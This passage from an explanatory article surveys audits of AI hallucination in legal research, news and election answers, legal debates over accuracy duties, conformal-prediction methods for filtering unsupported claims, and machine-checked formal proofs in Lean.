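- An answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, even if it is only partial. One false statement makes the whole answer incorrect.
- A correct answer is grounded if its main claims cite legal documents that support them and apply to the case. It is misgrounded if the citations don't support the claims, and ungrounded if there are no citations.

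A hallucination is an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Product | Correct and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
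| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | At least 17% | About half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a similar share of the questions. But Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, often could not answer because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. The complete answers it did give were more than twice as likely to mislead a lawyer as those from Lexis+ AI.

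Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement. If errors were spread evenly through the text, about 31% of answers as long as Westlaw's would contain a hallucination at Lexis+ AI's error rate per word. Length therefore explains only part of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

The tools did better than GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). But GPT-4 had no database to search and had been instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieval.

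LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense, because its tool did link to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. Westlaw's errors included reporting the opposite of what a court had decided while citing the real decision. Looking up the case would show only that it exists, so a lawyer has to read it to find this kind of mistake.

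Thomson Reuters replied in 2024 that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which were based on how customers used it. This doesn't strictly contradict the researchers' figure of 42%, because the tests used different questions and possibly different definitions of "accurate". The researchers deliberately included difficult questions, and outsiders could not inspect the questions the company used.

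Both figures date from March to May 2024, when the researchers ran their questions. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the results with caution because they seem to describe earlier versions of the products. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the newer versions are probably better, but that does not show that they never hallucinate.

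### News answers in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a much larger audit of news answers, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

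They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but significant problems with accuracy in only 20%. Sourcing problems, including missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim, affected 31%. In one answer, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three products had them in 30% to 37%. The overall rate of 45% therefore does not describe any one product. Without Gemini, it would have been about 34%.

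The rate of problems also depended on the questions. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions like the second would have produced a much lower rate from the same products. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't ask for this, and it may have affected how the assistants handled sources.

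Among answers that the BBC graded, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the study the EBU published in October 2025. Refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5% of all questions, so the improvement didn't come from declining to answer more often. At the time of publication, the EBU was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules or figures as current, and some gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An auditor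 who asks each question only once can't tell whether the answer will be different the next day.

### Voting deadlines before the 2026 midterms

Wrong voting information can do harm that a later correction won't undo. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner gave interim results for seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit had hired the firm Dewey Digital to ask the products about 63 close races, using wording from Google's most common search suggestions.

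In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked in Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

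McQue (2026) brought the results to a wider audience in a story for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

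OpenAI complained about an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". This seems to refer to a separate test in the same story, in which NPR posed as three New York voters and pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. The complaint hardly applies to questions taken from common searches.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* recounts that Meta and Google made much the same objection about the API to an earlier election test. The objection is reasonable for what voters see on a company's website, but other businesses build products on the API, and their customers may also lack the website's safeguards.

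Claude also changed during the month of the sample. On 15 October, Talk 1200's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic would add voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies election data. Answers collected before that change would be weak evidence of Claude's accuracy on Election Day.

Other audits from the same year produced higher figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. The figures can all be right, because answering a question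 about a registration deadline, answering a general question about elections and writing a whole voter guide are different tasks.

### How far an audit's error rate applies

An audit's error rate is specific to the questions, graders and dates used. If the 202 legal questions had been a random sample of everything lawyers ask, Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. But the researchers chose the questions, so the true rate for a particular law firm could lie well outside that range. Asking more questions of the same kind would shrink the margin but would not make the questions more typical of the firm's work.

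Graders add some uncertainty too. When a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers in the legal study, the verdicts matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. Even if graders always agreed, the rate they measured might not apply to every user, because an auditor's account is only one user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on research into how a chatbot's answers about elections differ between people.

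The mix of questions can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a sample week in September. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If all of these conversations were about how to vote and Claude got one in three wrong, the errors would have affected about 0.17% of US conversations in the September week and at least 1.7% on Election Day.

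An audit can't establish a maximum or minimum error rate for a product. The rate may be higher on questions the audit didn't test, and the developers may later reduce it. The BBC, for example, published its two rounds of grading only eight months apart. But a single error disproves a promise that there will be none, so the legal study could count against the broadest advertising claims without testing everything lawyers ask.

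An audit of finished answers also usually can't identify the cause of an error. If a chatbot gives last year's registration deadline, the search may have failed, the election office's page may have been out of date, or the model may have ignored a correct page. Distinguishing these causes would take a controlled experiment, which outsiders usually can't run on a commercial product.

It also helps to know how well people would do without the chatbot. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. That leaves many failures, but Caulfield, whom NPR interviewed, said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic".

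### A claimed rate of one in 100,000

Most audits measure a product's accuracy, but the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, examined accuracy figures that a company had already advertised. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them.

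A simple calculation shows how much evidence the claim would need. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a test of *n* independent summaries would find no severe hallucination with a probability of

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000, so an evaluator would have to check that many summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. The evaluator would also need a definition of "severe" and a way to catch nearly every such error, since a missed error would be counted as a success. The settlement's requirement to disclose definitions and methods is useful because without them nobody could tell what the advertised figure meant.

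### False statements about named people

European data protection law raises a different problem because it protects each individual, whatever a product's average accuracy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule in complaints against OpenAI.

The first complaint from noyb, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) recounts how the chatbot invented a story that he had murdered his children.

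A company could not answer the Norwegian man by pointing to a low average error rate, because the false story was about him. The remedy is also less obvious than for a database, where an employee could find and change the wrong entry. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which suggests that a model may have no such entry. Developers can instead make the model decline to answer questions about private individuals, filter its answers or have it look the person up, but none of these measures guarantees that every later statement about the person will be true.

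Companies also warn users about mistakes. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects several such warnings, including one that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Such a warning lowers what the company promises, but noyb argues that it does not remove the legal duty to keep personal data accurate.

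### Should the law require the truth?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, think the law should go further. They worry less about blatant inventions than about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain small errors, misleading references or bias. A reader may notice that a court case doesn't exist but accept an oversimplified account of a real one. They think many such errors could gradually damage science, education and public debate, even if no single error harms anyone enough to justify a lawsuit.

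Existing law does little about this. The authors find that duties to tell the truth in EU law are few, often vague, and mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or public bodies. They propose that companies providing language models should have a new duty to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to align their models with ground truth through open, democratic processes and draw on a wider and more representative range of sources. As a precedent for holding companies responsible for automated text, they cite a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google was liable for defamatory search suggestions.

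Despite its title, the paper by Wachter and colleagues proposes a duty to reduce errors, not a guarantee of total correctness. They say that removing every error before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth to check answers against, and they doubt that anyone could create one. A court would therefore have to decide how much reduction is enough.

Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main aim of regulation. They argue that EU rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy, encourage companies to improve whatever is easiest to check. A citation that links to a real case would pass a superficial test even if the case doesn't support the answer. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes a similar weakness in chatbots that got facts right but handled the context badly, which lent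 conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

They also argue that a more accurate system can do more harm because people stop checking it, which they call the accuracy paradox. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and its users check 60% of its answers and catch every error in those. They will be misled by 4% of the answers. If a better version is wrong only 5% of the time but its users no longer check anything, they will be misled by 5%.

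This shows only that the paradox is possible. If users of the better version kept checking even a quarter of its answers, fewer than 4% would mislead them. BBC research cited in the EBU report found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, so many people already trust these products more than the audits justify. But a single survey can't show whether trust grows faster than accuracy.

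The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues accept that accuracy should improve, and Wachter and colleagues want companies to do more than get isolated facts right. Both want models to reflect a wider range of sources and views. Li and colleagues would also require systems to express uncertainty and give users more control. To test whether such measures work, auditors would have to check whether answers are right and study what people believe and do after reading them.

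## Statistical guarantees by filtering claims

An audit measures how often a finished product is wrong. A developer can also start from an acceptable error rate and adjust the system to meet it. This is usually done with conformal prediction, a statistical method from the 1990s that uses a record of past errors to limit the probability of an error in the next case.

### A promise based on 99 past errors

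Suppose a taxi firm tells each caller when to expect a taxi, and has recorded how many minutes off each of its last 99 estimates was. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, the firm can promise a 90% chance that the next taxi will arrive within 12 minutes of the estimated time.

If the next trip is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which would put it within 12 minutes. This guarantee holds however the firm makes its estimates, but bad estimates lead to a wider margin.

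"No different in kind" is a loose way of stating exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the 100 trips would not change their joint probability. The assumption fails if the 99 recorded trips took place in July and the next one is in a snowstorm.

In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

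The next case falls within the threshold with probability k/(n + 1). If no two scores are equal, this probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Statisticians call it "coverage", but "success probability" is clearer because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of questions that a system answers.

| Past cases (n) | (n + 1) × 0.9 | Threshold for a 10% error rate | Success probability |
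|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | None, as there is no 9th score | – |
| 9 | 9 | The largest score | 90% |
| 10 | 9.9 | The largest score | 90.9% |
| 99 | 90 | The 90th smallest score | 90% |
| 100 | 90.9 | The 91st smallest score | 90.1% |

With 99 cases, the general formula gives a range of 90% to 91%, and the exact figure is 90%. With eight cases, no finite threshold is strict enough to guarantee 90%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 cases.

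### Deleting the doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to written answers. The system splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes those that score below a threshold and joins up the rest. To set the threshold, people first check the claims in a set of calibration answers against a reference, such as Wikipedia.

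Suppose a short biography contains these four claims.

| Claim | Confidence | Supported by the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a journalist | 0.95 | Yes |
| She worked for a national newspaper | 0.80 | Yes |
| She was born in July | 0.60 | No |
| She taught at a university | 0.40 | Yes |

To leave only supported claims, the system has to delete every claim that scores 0.60 or less, including the true claim about teaching, so this answer's own score is 0.60. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the developer sorts the 99 answer scores and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold for all future answers. With eight calibration answers and the same target, the threshold is infinite and the system must delete every claim.

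Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on answers from GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections. GPT-4 also split the answers into claims and scored the claims. The scoring method that worked best was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many supported each claim.

Before filtering, no more than 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers free of unsupported claims by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by about as much.

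One of the problems was to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly reduced the first and last terms to i but got the middle one wrong, giving a total of 3i. The filtered answer stopped at i + i⁻²⁵ + i. Everything left in it was correct, but the student still had to finish the problem.

### What the 90% refers to

Under this guarantee, the reference supports every claim left in the answer with at least 90% probability, on average over exchangeable questions. This is stricter than a promise that 90% of claims are right, because a single unsupported claim makes the answer a failure. If an answer had ten claims and each was independently right 99% of the time, all ten would be right only about 90% of the time.

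An answer with no claims counts as a success, so a system that deleted everything would meet any target. Suppose the filter empties 40% of answers, and 10% of all answers still contain an unsupported claim. This meets a 10% target, but one in six of the non-empty answers contains an unsupported claim. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a 10% selective error rate, which would count only the questions the system answers.

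The average is also taken over the random choice of calibration answers. If a developer drew 99 independent answers and set the threshold once, the true success probability would typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%, and in about 6% of cases it would be below 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto found a standard deviation of about nine points when they repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, although part of that came from testing on only 25 answers. Using more calibration answers reduces this variation.

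The filter can delete the most important claim and still meet its guarantee. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to guarantee that a summary keeps important content instead. After calibration on 100 documents, the system keeps at least a chosen share of the important sentences, with a chosen probability. It copies the sentences word for word, and the guarantee no longer holds if a language model then rewrites them.

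### New topics, changed facts and faulty labels

Exchangeability fails when users start asking about something new. If the calibration questions are about famous people and users ask about local councillors, the model may be just as confident even though far fewer of its claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the questions change drastically. Calibration questions should therefore come from the people who will use the product.

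The facts can also change while the questions stay the same. If a developer calibrated a system in March 2026 and its model has no access to later news, the system would still name Keir Starmer as prime minister in August, in its answer and in all five extra answers. The outdated claim would get the highest possible score and survive the filter. Someone could relabel the calibration answers and recalculate the threshold, but only after noticing that the facts had changed.

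Faulty labels weaken the guarantee even when nothing changes, because it covers only what the labellers would approve. If they miss a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a 90% guarantee that they would approve an answer becomes only an 85% guarantee that it contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in labels by paid crowd workers. They also counted subjective claims as supported.

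Many later researchers have used a language model to label claims, which is cheaper but adds another source of error. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 40 claims. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.898, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. Forty claims are too few to show how accurate the labels are in each subject.

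Joining the remaining claims into readable text is another weak point. The proof assumes that this step adds and removes nothing, but GPT-4 did the joining in the experiments. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest also showing users the list of claims so that they can compare it with the text.

### How an average of 90% can hide a topic at 60%

The guarantee is marginal, so it can hold even if the success probability is much lower for one topic than for the others. Suppose nine in ten questions are about films and the rest are about medicines. If the success probability is 93.3% for films and 60% for medicines, the average is still about 90%. This gap arises because the same threshold applies to both topics. If the model tends to assign higher confidence to false claims about medicines than to those about films, a threshold strict enough for films will let through too many false medical claims.

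Rubashevskii and colleagues measured this effect on eight topics, with 300 answers for each. They set the target at 80% and calibrated one threshold on all the topics together. The table gives the success probability for five of the topics when Gemma-3 12B, a fairly small open model, wrote the answers.

| Topic | One threshold for all | Threshold adapted to the prompt | Separate threshold for each topic |
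|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |

The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each topic. The developer must then choose the topics in advance, recognise the topic of each new question and label enough answers for every topic. Eight topics with 99 calibration answers each would take 792 labelled answers, and answers could still be less reliable than promised on part of a topic, such as sculptures among the artworks.

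The adapted threshold doesn't need topic labels. Rubashevskii and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, train a small network to predict from those numbers how strict the filter has to be, and calibrate the result on separate data. This reduced the average gap to the 80% target across all eight topics from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. The proof guarantees only the overall average, so the improvement by topic is an experimental result that may not carry over to other topics.

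Neither repair made the answers much fuller. The single threshold had removed 81% of Gemma's correct claims, and the adapted threshold removed about as many. These models are much weaker than GPT-4, and their confidence scores did not separate true claims from false ones well.

### Guarantees for groups and prompts

Ideally, a guarantee would hold for each prompt separately. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) explains that this is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. Most prompts have never occurred before, so there are no past errors on the same prompt to rank a new error against. A filter that had to be safe for every prompt, whatever the data were like, could keep almost no claims.

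They offer guarantees for groups instead, such as medical topics or sources of questions, and the groups may overlap. They also let the promised probability vary. When someone asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter had to delete nearly the whole answer to guarantee it at 90%. At 63%, the filter could keep almost all of the answer, and the user would see that the guarantee was only 63%.

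The varying probability is useful only if it is calibrated. Cherian and colleagues prove that, within each group, answers with a stated probability of, say, 70–80% are free of false claims 70–80% of the time. In their experiments on medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and succeeded for most answers, with stated probabilities from 50% to 85%. A user can then decide whether a probability of 63% is good enough, though few people would rely on it for a medical decision.

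They also trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones. With the guarantee fixed at 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The method still needs exchangeable questions, correct labels and groups chosen beforehand.

Other researchers have changed what is guaranteed. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers and uses a threshold based on features of the prompt to return a set that should contain at least one correct answer. The guarantee covers groups defined by those features, and the user still has to work out which answer in the set is right. A second version allows for an unlucky calibration sample, but it also assumes that the scores vary smoothly.

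*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the average share of false claims in medical answers instead of requiring every claim to be true. A stricter filter can raise this share, which makes calibration harder. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, deleting a true claim raises the share of false claims from 10% to about 11%. The method therefore accepts a threshold only if all stricter thresholds also pass. It also assumes that small changes in the calibration data have little effect on the result.

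### Reasoning steps that depend on each other

Filtering claims one at a time can break a chain of reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways and sets the results equal. The older filter deleted the second calculation but kept the equation that used it, so a reader could not tell where one side of the equation came from.

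Their method keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. GPT-4o first graphs which steps depend on which. The filter then removes whole branches, and calibration ensures that each remaining step follows from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. On mathematics problems, the researchers reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

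The proof assumes that the graph is correct, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues concede they can't strictly enforce. If GPT-4o overlooks a dependency, the filter may keep a step and delete its justification. They also leave "follows from" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an explanation for a schoolchild. The guarantee therefore depends on what kind of reader the labellers have in mind.

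At higher targets the filter removed many more true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the hand-made confidence scores led it to remove nearly 60% of all true claims. The researchers trained a scoring function to keep as many true claims as possible, which is difficult because deleting one step also deletes everything that depends on it. For guarantees of 90–99%, the trained scores kept up to 141% more true claims on one set of problems and up to 61% more on another. The original filter then uses these scores, so the guarantee still requires exchangeable problems and a correct graph.

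### Choosing among whole answers

A filter can only remove text, so its answers get shorter as the target rises. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answers intact and changes which ones the system gives. For each question, the model writes 20 answers. GPT-4o rates its confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier claims are right, and the product of these ratings is the score for the whole answer. Ten claims rated 0.95 each would give a score of about 0.6.

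The system discards every answer that scores below a calibrated threshold and picks at random from the rest. It can also abstain. Before filtering, abstaining has a weight of 10% and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. If 18 answers pass, their combined weight is 81%, so the system abstains with a probability of 10/91, or 11%. If four pass, their combined weight is 18% and the probability of abstaining rises to 36%. If none pass, the system always abstains.

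Emmenegger and colleagues compared the new method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. As the target rose, the filter left more mathematical solutions unfinished. The new method abstained more, but the solutions it gave became more likely to be complete.

The results for biographies were less clear. The new method gave fuller biographies, but GPT-5.4, which rated them, rated a heavily cut biography above no biography. When the system did answer, its answers were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The guarantee allows this because it counts abstentions as successes. If a system with a 90% target abstains half the time, as many as one in five of the answers it gives could contain a false claim.

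The method still assumes exchangeable questions and correct labels. The guarantee for a limited number of calibration questions also holds only if the system samples a fixed batch of answers in the same way as during calibration. For other ways of sampling, the proof shows only that the error rate approaches the target as the number of sampled answers grows.

### Repeating a task and letting a judge choose

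Some tasks always have the same input and a single right answer, such as finding a particular word in a contract. For these, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose running the task several times, each time in a new conversation. If each run succeeds with a probability of 60%, five independent runs all fail with a probability of

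0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

This calculation is right for a single task on which the model really does succeed 60% of the time. Developers, however, are more likely to know an average over many tasks. Suppose the model always fails on 20% of the tasks and succeeds 75% of the time on the others. The average is still 60%, but the probability that all five runs fail is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 20%.

More runs would hardly help, because nearly all of that 20% comes from tasks the model can't do. If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, all five runs fail on 40% of the tasks.

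Rautenberg and Schippkus also need a way to find a right answer among the five, since picking one at random would succeed only 60% of the time. They use a second language model, the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Then 45% of all answers are right and accepted, and 10% are wrong and accepted. The chosen answer therefore has a 10/55, or about 18%, chance of being wrong, however many times the task runs. Their theorem on "pipeline failure" doesn't count these errors, because they define failure as the judge accepting nothing.

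A separate theorem shows that a panel of judges can make wrong choices rare. If 17 independent judges of the same quality vote on the answers that the first judge accepted, the probability of choosing a wrong answer falls from 18% to about 0.3%. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, as copies of one model easily could, the probability stays at 18%.

The experiments could not test for this. Rautenberg and Schippkus ran three word-finding tasks 10,000 times each and simulated the judges by flipping the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time. Every error was therefore independent by design, so the results matched the formulas, as expected.

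Rautenberg and Schippkus point out that a language model can often judge perfectly whether an answer is exactly a given word. However, anyone who can supply that word already knows the answer. A judge is more useful when it can check an answer without having it in advance. For example, a calculator can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 even if nobody knew the factors before.

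## Answers checked by formal proof

A program called a proof assistant can check a whole mathematical argument, just as a calculator can check a multiplication. The author must write every step precisely enough for a computer to test.

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "if A, then B". For example, if a list contains "12 is a multiple of 4" and "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even", the next entry can be "12 is even". A program can check this step by comparing symbols, without a definition of "multiple". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, remarks that no mathematician he knows of has submitted an article that strictly follows Hilbert's system. Papers leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and errors in those steps can go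 unnoticed.

### A reliable theorem from an unreliable model

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel tests every inference against the given definitions and assumptions (*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, 2026). An author can leave a gap marked "sorry" or add an axiom, so a proof is complete only if it has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms.

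A language model can write the steps. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls such a model a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", which nobody has to trust because the kernel rejects incorrect proofs. With the earlier judge, which accepted a quarter of the wrong answers, about 18% of the chosen answers were wrong. With a checker that accepts no wrong proofs, that figure would be zero, even if only one in a thousand of the model's attempts were right. A worse model needs more attempts, but the theorems that pass are just as reliable. The model may find no proof, and because of undecidability, no search can settle every question. The system is therefore sound, but nobody can say in advance how much it will cover.

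### A counterexample to the invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026) describes the invariant subspace problem as the question of whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed, non-trivial invariant subspace.

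A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, like ordinary space, but can have infinitely many dimensions. "Separable" limits how large it can be. An operator here is a rule that moves points while preserving sums and multiples, and is bounded if it never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is non-trivial if it is neither the zero point alone nor the whole space, and closed if it contains every point that its own points come arbitrarily close to.

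The problem was still open in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace, that an internal Claude model had found. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the written solution takes five pages and that its formal version passed a machine check.

Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical results, then rebuilt the formal proof from its source files. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof has no gaps, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and passed three checkers written in different programming languages. To test one of the checkers, the auditors removed an axiom from its list of permitted axioms, and it rejected the proof.

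The auditors examined the statement as carefully as the proof. They expanded its definitions until only terms from Lean's standard mathematical library were left, and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof failed, as expected, because the altered theorem is false. For any non-zero point x, the finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on, where T is the operator, form an invariant subspace that is too small to fill the whole space.

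In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every such operator has a non-trivial closed invariant subspace. The checked proof shows that both were mistaken.

Formal proofs can be far longer than this one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that took Claude about eleven days, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that it is over 13 million lines long. Nobody is likely to read every line, but anyone who trusts the checker needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's theorem, that is little more than the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

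### Proving the wrong statement

A specification is the precise statement of what counts as correct, which here means the theorem and its definitions. The kernel can't detect a mistake in the specification. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in a few lines of code. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that is not the sum of two natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

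No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The formal version therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The equation is true of 1, but the textbook's r doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can recognise every case of this kind, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

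Even if a second program helps with the check, a person must eventually judge whether a formal statement means what they had in mind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a mechanical comparison needs two formal statements, so someone must first formalise the informal question again, and that new version might not match the question either. The judgement is easy for Fermat's theorem but can be hard for a new theory with dozens of definitions.

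### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues show this with four worked examples, two from short exchanges with a chatbot and two from a major research result.

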